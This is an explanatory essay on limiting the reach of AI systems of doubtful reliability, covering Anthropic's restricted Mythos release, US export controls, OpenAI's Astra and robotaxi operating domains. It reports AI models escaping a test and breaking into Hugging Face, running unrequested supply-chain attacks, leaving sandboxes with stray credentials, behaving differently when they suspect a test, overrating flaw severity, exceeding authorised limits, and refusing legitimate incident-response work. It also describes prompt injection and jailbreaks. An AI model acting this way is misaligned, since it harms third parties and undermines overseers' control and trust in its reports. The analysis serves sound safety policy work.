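# Limiting the reach of AI systems whose reliability is in doubt

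## What limiting an AI system's reach means, and when it makes sense

Limiting the reach of an AI system means deciding who may use it, where it runs, what it may access or change, and how many copies of it exist. Owners of other risky things routinely set similar limits. Railways fence their tracks, and drug companies test a new medicine on a few hundred people before selling it to millions. Such limits are more attractive for AI systems because their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system does well on examples, and nobody can reliably work out from those numbers how the system will handle an input it has never seen.

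An owner often has to decide what to do with a useful system that could do serious damage if it failed, when testing cannot settle whether it will fail. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is about even. The standard for commercial aircraft amounts to no more than one catastrophic failure in about a billion hours. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show that a system meets this standard. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

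Software that runs entirely inside computers can be tested faster than aircraft, since a million copies running at once could complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. But those hours are evidence of reliability only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for the inputs that testers left out.

Reach is how many people, places, tasks and connected systems an AI system can affect. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do when nobody is attacking it. Security is how well it withstands people who try to steal, corrupt or misuse it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, makes nearly the same distinction between reliability and security, but calls reliability "safety", and gives an example of a problem with each. In the first, an agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as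 producing text) tried to delete all of a Meta employee's messages, with no attacker involved. In the second, a researcher in 2025 found 18 scientific papers containing hidden text that instructed any AI reviewer to give a positive review. A trial with ordinary users has a decent chance of revealing faults like the agent's, but it reveals much less about vulnerability to hidden text, because ordinary users don't write any.

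Four measures limit what a failure or an attack can cost:

- Restricted access lets only chosen users, uses or places have the system. The driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, an example in *The Safety of Autonomy*, run only on tracks that physical barriers keep people off.
- Isolation cuts the connections between a system and everything outside a set boundary. A model on a computer with no network link to the outside world is behind an air gap, the strictest version.
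- Compartmentalisation divides data, permissions and tasks so that a failure in one part does not spread to the others. A coding agent might have the password to a test database and none to the live one.
- Dispersal spreads copies or equipment over several sites, so that no single loss takes everything. A company might run the same model from data centres in three countries.

Dispersal protects the owner against losing the system altogether but, unlike the other measures, does not limit the system's reach. It can also work against those measures, because each additional site is another place from which someone could steal the system.

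### Weights, instances and hardware

People say "the system" for three different things, and a measure that protects one of them may do nothing for the others.

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the file that contains them and suitable computers can run the model. Comiter (2019) pointed out in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model is "just a digital file", which people can steal or corrupt like any photograph or document. Copying a leading model costs almost nothing, although training one costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rescorla.

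An instance is one running copy of a model. With enough computers, an owner can start a thousand instances in the morning and stop them in the evening. The hardware consists of those computers and the buildings and power lines that serve them. Like any other industrial plant, it is scarce, takes a long time to build, and stays where it is installed.

Each extra copy of an AI model gives thieves another target, and nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. This is a problem for products that contain the model. Comiter noted that an adversary can buy a self-driving car, extract the model from its on-board computer, and use it to prepare attacks on other cars.

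Backups make the destruction of an AI system's weights less serious, because a single copy restores them completely, but they don't make the destruction of its hardware any less serious. A company that has backups when its data centre burns down keeps everything the model learned in training, but it can't serve its customers.

Copying an AI system gives no protection against a shared fault, which is a flaw that every copy inherits from the original. Copies of a weights file are identical bit for bit, unlike two aircraft of the same type, which differ slightly in wear and repairs. Models that are only partly derived from the same source can also share faults. Comiter wanted operators to map which systems share datasets or models, so that when one is found to be compromised they know immediately which others to suspect.

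The owner could try to make the system safer by running different models side by side. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such combinations are generally more reliable than a single model, but they doubt that anyone can show by how much. If failures were independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million, but Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. Some situations are hard for every system, such as when another car has just thrown a pedestrian under the wheels, and these cases do not become rarer as engineers collect more of them.

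Exact copies of a model do not always act alike, however. Rescorla notes that many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Copies of such a model share a fault only as a tendency to fail, so ten instances need not all go wrong on the same input at the same moment. This makes accidents somewhat less worrying, but it helps less against attackers, who can try again.

### Why engineers limit reach instead of repairing the model

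The alternative to limiting a system's reach is to find the flaw and fix it, which safety engineers would prefer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a practice in which engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to mitigate it. To prevent a fire, for example, they remove fuel and sources of ignition. Where they can't, they install a suppression system, and then they have to worry about that system failing.

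Nuclear plants use several layers of control. An operating system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, which engineers keep simple enough to verify. The other two layers are there largely to keep emergency shutdowns rare, because each one is disruptive and expensive.

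Eliminating a flaw, the top-ranked option, is hard with AI because an engineer has to understand the component well enough to find the flaw. Lohn (2020) argued in *Hacking AI* that this approach fails for machine learning, at least against attackers. In one demonstration, a common image-recognition model classified a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of changes too small for a person to notice, the model classified the image as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

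Researchers had proposed many defences against such tricks, but other researchers kept breaking them, a cycle Lohn compared to a game of Whack-a-Mole. A defence might work against an attacker who keeps the average change per pixel small but fail against one who keeps the largest change small. Retraining a model also took more resources than finding the next attack. Lohn concluded that protection has to come mostly from the system around the model. For example, a sticker on a stop sign might make a car's camera read it as a 45 mph limit, but the car could still avoid a crash if its radar detects crossing traffic or a fixed rule forbids crossing a blind junction at speed.

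The same reasoning applies to theft. An owner can keep the model on a classified server and let only cleared analysts see its output. Lohn expected this to reduce the risk that outsiders copy the model or reconstruct its training data from its answers. However, fewer people can then use the model, and they must follow security rules. Less demanding measures, such as capping the number of queries, also restrict use, so a company that earns money on every query will not be keen to adopt them.

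The classified server protects the model file, but the model is as easy to fool as before. Comiter gives the example of a military system that recognises enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the owner guards the data and the model perfectly, the enemy can record its own aircraft's signatures and build a similar model to practise on.

The models that Lohn and Comiter had in mind were mostly classifiers, which label images or sounds. Most of their analysis still applies to the systems of 2025 and 2026, if Rescorla's survey, a working draft of July 2026, is right. Nobody yet knows how to prevent the doctored-image attack, and prevention may be impossible. Language models have a weakness of their own, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model is to read. The attack works because the user's instructions and the material reach the model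 as a single stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably keep the two apart. Researchers have published many defences, along with attacks that break them, and no robust defence is known. Current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to restrict the damage. Lohn reached more or less the same conclusion in the 2020 paper, which hardly discusses language models.

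Defences inside the model still have some value. Rescorla calls the guardrails on models that a company hosts on its own computers "modestly effective", and Lohn acknowledged that defences can make attacks harder. But the evidence suggests that an owner should not rely on these defences alone for anything important.

The 2020 argument is weaker now in a couple of ways. The car in the stop-sign example can check its camera against radar, but much of what language models produce has no comparable check. As Rescorla observes, limiting an agent's tools can stop an injected instruction from sending out the user's email, but not from producing a glowing review of a bad paper. The classified server has also become somewhat less useful. It denies attackers a capability only while they cannot get something similar elsewhere, and by 2026 anyone could download and run quite capable open-weight models.

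Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar view by considering reliability, without assuming an attacker. They contrast two ways of gaining confidence in a system that contains AI. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to establish that the AI component itself behaves well, through carefully prepared training data, analysis and testing. Under the "dependability" perspective, they trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby expect real systems to fall somewhere between these two extremes.

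Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. AI may fly it in any way within that block. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The engineers who certify the aircraft don't need to know how the AI works, because the safety claim doesn't depend on the AI.

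A self-driving car is much harder to guard. A guard that checks whether a manoeuvre is safe must know where the other road users are, and finding them takes machine learning, so the guard shares the weakness it is meant to cover. A simple radar with emergency brakes avoids this problem, but it misses some hazards and its interventions are crude. Designers can instead restrict where the vehicle goes. A shuttle bus on its own track needs no sophisticated perception. A less drastic option is to narrow the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, for example to motorways, which are easier than city streets.

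Besides keeping the damage small, limiting a system's reach can make its world small enough for a simple guard to suffice, and engineers can verify such a guard. It is much less clear how far this idea carries over to language models. It should work where an ordinary program can check the output, as with a schedule or some kinds of software code, because then it doesn't matter how the model produced that output. For advice or a meeting summary, nobody has anything like the navigation system.

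### When a partial limit beats all or nothing

Comiter proposed that anyone planning an AI system should first conduct a "suitability test" with five questions: how much value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost without the system, and whether there are alternatives. The answer can lie anywhere between full autonomy and no AI. That seems right, but the owner can't tell from these questions alone where on that range to stop, and some simple arithmetic helps.

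Suppose an owner can give a system to any share r of its potential users, from 0 to 1. Each user gains a benefit b and brings an expected harm h, which is the probability of a failure times its cost. The value per potential user is then

r × (b − h).

This is a straight line in r, so the best choice is always at one end. If b is larger than h, the owner should serve everyone. If h is larger, the owner should serve no one. Serving half the users gives away half the gain in the good case and accepts half the loss in the bad one. Comiter's example of a filter for extremist content on a social network belongs at the "everyone" end. A successful attack leaves the network no worse off than it would be with no filter, and human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume. (This does assume that the network hasn't dismissed its human reviewers in the meantime.)

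So whoever proposes a partial limit has to say what bends the line.

Harm may grow faster than reach. If releasing a system to a fraction r of users brings a benefit of r and an expected harm of 2r², full release is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and no release is worth 0. The best choice is to serve a quarter of the users, which is worth 0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125. Harm can grow this way when users rely on one another as a fallback. For example, patients can go to another clinic if the software fails in one, but not if it fails in every clinic on the same morning.

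A shared fault does not produce this curve by itself. If all copies fail together but each failure does the same harm it would have done alone, expected harm is still proportional to reach and the all-or-nothing result still holds. Simultaneous failure changes the result only if it makes each failure more harmful, or if the owner cares about the worst case as well as the average, as a firm would if one very bad day could bankrupt it.

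A partial limit also makes sense when most of the benefit goes to a few users. Suppose one user in a hundred gains 50 from the system, the rest gain 0.5 each, and every user brings an expected harm of 2. Serving everyone is then worth about −1 per potential user, while serving only the one in a hundred is worth +0.48. To do this, the owner has to be able to identify those users and keep everybody else from getting access through them. Similarly, if a few places account for most of the harm, the owner can leave them out.

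The last possibility is that a small release teaches the owner something. Take a system with a benefit of 1 per user and a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cost 20 per user. The owner can hold it back, release it to everyone, or try it on 1 percent of users and then release it to the rest only if it proves sound. Assume that the trial reveals the flaw if there is one. The values per potential user are:

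| | No release | Full release | Trial on 1%, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is sound (90%) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| System is flawed (10%) | 0 | −19 | −0.19 |
| Expected value | 0 | −1 | about +0.88 |

The trial makes the system worth releasing, even though no one has improved it. But nearly all of the gain depends on the assumption that the trial always catches the flaw. If the trial catches it only with probability q, the expected value becomes −1 + 1.88q, which is positive only when q is above about 53 percent. A trial that misses the flaw half the time is worse than doing nothing, because when it misses the flaw, the owner goes ahead with full release.

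Engineers have their own version of this reasoning, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new type of aircraft or control system starts with few copies in service, so in its first year it might need to run only 100,000 hours in total without a serious failure. If careful design already gives good reason to think the system has no faults, n hours of clean testing support a prediction of roughly 10n more, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The first year's experience then supports the larger fleet of the second year, and so on. The factor of ten depends on that prior reason for confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built on machine learning may not qualify for it. Without it, n clean hours give only even odds of n more, and a month's trial on one copy in a hundred collects only as much operating time as the full fleet does in about seven hours.

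A trial also requires that the owner be able to stop it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access for the 1 percent of users in the trial. An open-weight model can't really be released to 1 percent of users in this way because, as Rescorla stresses, a model can't be withdrawn once it is public. Attack techniques discovered later will also work on the copies already out.

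## Release to vetted organisations only: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations were to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free usage, plus $4 million for open-source security groups.

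Anthropic reasoned that the same skill serves attackers and defenders, and that it did not yet have safeguards that could recognise and block dangerous requests. It planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker model, where mistakes would matter less. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon, so the partners had limited time. One condition under which a partial limit makes sense is that a few users account for most of the benefit, and Glasswing meets it. When the maintainers of an operating system repair a flaw, everyone who runs that system is safer.

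There was decent evidence of Mythos Preview's ability, although a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing". *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes Anthropic's own figures from a test in which its previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison also checked one of the announced discoveries himself. He found the repair in the public records of the OpenBSD operating system, and the code around it was indeed about 27 years old. He concluded that the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

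*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model, despite the restriction, since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. The members had not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic told reporters that it had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's systems, as The Next Web reported.

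David Lindner, the security chief of a software firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. Even if each of 3,000 people had only a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 95 percent. Lindner also thought that China must already have got in, but that was a guess. The outsiders used a hosted model and did not have its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out, but only once it knew about them. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

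On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. In the announcement of 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It said afterwards that it had doubled the number of people working on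 the problem in the month before the launch. That may well be true, but a week is a short time to go from lacking such safeguards to having them, especially when nobody had built them before.

Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation for dangerous cybersecurity work. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic set the classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a search for vulnerabilities, and a band of probably harmless requests that it calls the safety margin. The margin annoys legitimate users, but it makes jailbreaks (tricks that get a request past the safeguards) less useful, because a small jailbreak will usually unlock only requests within the margin. Anthropic expected people to find small jailbreaks. It worried more about a universal jailbreak, which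 would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and testers had not found one by the end of June.

With this split, Anthropic began withholding only certain tasks from the public rather than a whole model. Helping with a biologist's grant application or a company's accounts carries little risk of enabling a cyberattack, so there was never much reason to keep Mythos from people who do that work. But Anthropic now relies on guardrails, which Rescorla called only "modestly effective", to stop the general public from using a very capable model for cyberattacks.

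### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026).

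The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everybody, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic explained on 30 June that it did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic then tried the same material on other models. Several weaker models, including the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same attack code. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed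 an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The administration disagreed. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Officials also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It is hard for an outsider to settle the dispute, because the comparison with other models is Anthropic's own and the letter contained no technical details. According to teiss, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which, if true, makes the reversal even odder.

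Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat Fable's answer to a user's question as a release of the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department itself said that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

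In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign ones.

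In return, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and tell it about malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's last letter. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

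An owner can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own or its partners' computers. In this episode, Anthropic took only hours to disable a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But an owner can restrict access only by using what it knows about its users. Anthropic didn't know which users were foreigners, so an order about foreigners shut out everyone. The government could then readmit vetted organisations by name, because Anthropic knew which ones it had vetted.

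Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement in later versions and given more people access. In October it divided its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for fewer restrictions, into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, again describes one underlying model with two sets of rules, and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing and that the safeguards are as robust as before.

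The difference between the restricted model and the others has become less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results for a test in which the model has to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 percent. Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, found 81.3 percent after Anthropic switched off its safeguards. Mythos 5.2 leads again with 89.6 percent, but controlling who may use any strong model without its safeguards now matters more than controlling access to Mythos itself. Anthropic's verification programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well.

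### GPT-6 Astra, and doubts that vetting cannot settle

OpenAI has also restricted access to its models. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. In September it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, but it still released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a rollout that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI said it planned to widen that group through its Daybreak programme.

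Both companies therefore let almost anyone use their strongest models for most purposes and reserve the cyber functions for users they have checked. Checking users addresses the risk that a criminal or a hostile government will misuse the model, but not the risk that the model will do something harmful that no user asked for.

That second worry has already come true. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and, without any instruction to do so, broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. Five US senators described the incident in a letter of 3 August, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. There was no outside user to vet, because OpenAI's own staff were running the models.

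Vetted users may even be more exposed than ordinary ones, because their version has fewer safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a simulated network, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through the software it gets from others) on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An honest security firm with full access could encounter this behaviour in its own work.

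Anthropic has run a comparable test on its own models. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
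| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, if it is real. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't, and Anthropic concedes that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Even 3.1 percent comes to more than 50 scenarios. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, the model with the 39 percent figure, to organisations that look after critical infrastructure because those were the organisations it trusted.

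Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could have released it to approved customers only, but vetting customers would not have kept the model within those limits. When the doubt is about the model itself, its owner has to fix it, withhold it, or limit what it can access, whoever is using it.

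### What the partners found and fixed

Restricting release was meant to allow time for repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These figures come from Anthropic or its partners.

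Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. It publishes more detail here, and the numbers, again its own, shrink quickly from one step to the next:

| Open-source vulnerabilities rated high or critical, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
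| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Finding flaws had become easy, but checking, reporting and repairing them still required people. Many maintainers of open-source projects are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Some of the delay is explained by the industry's custom of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the software's maintainers prepare a repair. In that case, the number of repairs should have risen steeply over the summer.

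The number of repairs rose slowly. Nearly five months into Project Glasswing, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reports 202 fixed vulnerabilities out of 26,153 claimed findings, or 0.8 percent. That percentage is a little unfair, because Anthropic had not yet told the maintainers about most of the findings. Of those it had reported and not withdrawn, about 9 percent were fixed. Anthropic claimed 421 repairs on its own dashboard, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

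He also found that Claude had exaggerated the severity of flaws. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. In 18 cases the maintainers had fixed the problem before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's firm sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest. However, he worked from Anthropic's published records and judged such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

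The projects' ability to make repairs seems to matter at least as much as the model. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, a product that then ran on a generally available model, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Glasswing probably did the most good at partners like Mozilla that could likewise fix what they found. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

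### How long the head start lasts

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

The prediction came true early for one competitor, OpenAI, which placed Astra at its Critical level three months later. In Anthropic's comparison table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent on a test of cyberattack skills and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent, but each company's models worked on different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its strongest cyber functions restricted. Two companies with similar models and similar rules can together preserve the head start. It ends when someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. An open-weight release would end it permanently, because users can remove safeguards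 from a model they run themselves.

Open-weight models were still some way behind in the autumn. In September, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had led that index with 53 earlier in the month. But an index of general ability is a poor guide to hacking skill, and it does not show how many months behind the open-weight models were. There may be no gap for simple work, if Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the Amazon report. Restriction can only delay access to harder work, such as chaining several flaws together into one attack.

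Even the longer end of Anthropic's forecast looks short given the pace of repairs. By Garrity's count, Anthropic had reported roughly 2,500 findings to maintainers in about five months. At that rate it would need almost four more years just to report the rest, or nearly two if half of the findings proved trivial and were dropped. The pace may well increase, and the worst flaws are presumably dealt with first. But a year's head start would leave most of the known flaws in open-source software unrepaired unless checking and patching became several times faster.

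### Defenders who were left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly technology giants, and critics see this kind of restriction as an advantage for them. They can repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors can't buy, while the smaller firms face the same attackers. Lindner expected AI-aided attacks to hit small companies hardest, and thought that a firm defending itself without AI had no chance of keeping up. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

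The best-known example comes from the attack on Hugging Face. According to the senators' letter, the company had to rely on a Chinese model during the breach because a US frontier model refused too many requests to be much help with the investigation. To work out what an intruder has done, an investigator has to show the model attack code and ask how it works. A classifier may block such requests because they closely resemble an intruder's. An open-weight model run on the company's own computers has no outside classifier to block them.

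So American safeguards hindered the victim of an attack that an American company's models had carried out. The case is about refusals by a publicly sold model more than about the Glasswing list, but a developer that reserves cyber work for vetted users has to refuse it to everybody else, including some defenders in the middle of an emergency. The senators, who were mainly worried about competition, warned that sudden government restrictions, and companies that overcorrect in response, would push customers towards Chinese models. When defenders leave, the developer loses their reports of what attackers are doing as well as their business.

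The developers reply that the restriction is temporary and that the benefits reach people who never use the model. Glasswing's partners maintain software that billions of people use, so a small school is safer when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw. Anthropic also points to its donations, the tools it shares with security teams on request, and the growing number of organisations it admits. Since November, business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code and tracks the repairs. This is a clever compromise, because the product limits the model to defensive work and Anthropic does not have to decide whether each customer should have access to the model's full abilities.

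The reply is fairly convincing for finding flaws in widely used software, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle and thousands of additional searchers would mostly add to the backlog. It is weaker for organisations with code of their own that no partner will ever look at, though the Claude Security offer helps those that can pay. It is weakest for a company that is under attack and needs help that day. Unless the company applied to a verification programme before the attack, an open-weight model will probably be quicker.

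## Robotaxis: limits on where they drive, and recalls of a whole fleet

A robotaxi company carries almost anyone who has its app but limits where and when its driverless cars run, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI limit who may use their most capable models. The conditions in which a car is allowed to drive itself are called its operational design domain, or operating domain for short. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2016) include road type and speed range in these conditions, and companies also set limits on districts, weather and hours.

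Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A car whose map contains no freeways will not plan a route along one, and enforcing this limit doesn't require knowing how well its software would drive there. Other limits, such as keeping out of deep water, work only if the car or its owner detects that conditions have changed.

### California's permits

In California the operating domain is also a legal limit. A company may not deploy driverless cars on public roads until the DMV has approved its application, and the DMV has a separate application for changing the operating conditions later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the steps under rules adopted in April 2026. A company tests first with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. It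 must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

Fifty thousand miles is about four years of driving for one American. That is enough to identify a car that can't drive, but it shows almost nothing about how often the car would have serious accidents, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, provides more than half a million trips a week. If a trip averages five miles, its fleet covers 50,000 miles in less than four hours. Most of the assurance that a robotaxi is safe therefore has to come from the safety case and from what happens after deployment.

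The new rules are stronger on that later stage. When public safety requires it, the DMV can now restrict how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

### How Waymo widened its domain

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expands in steps. It begins with trials on closed courses, then moves to phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reported that Waymo was in 11 US markets in May 2026. By November it was in 15. Waymo's employees had been riding on Phoenix freeways without a driver since early 2024, but the company opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco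 Bay Area, as Fox News reported. It later added freeway trips in Miami and Austin.

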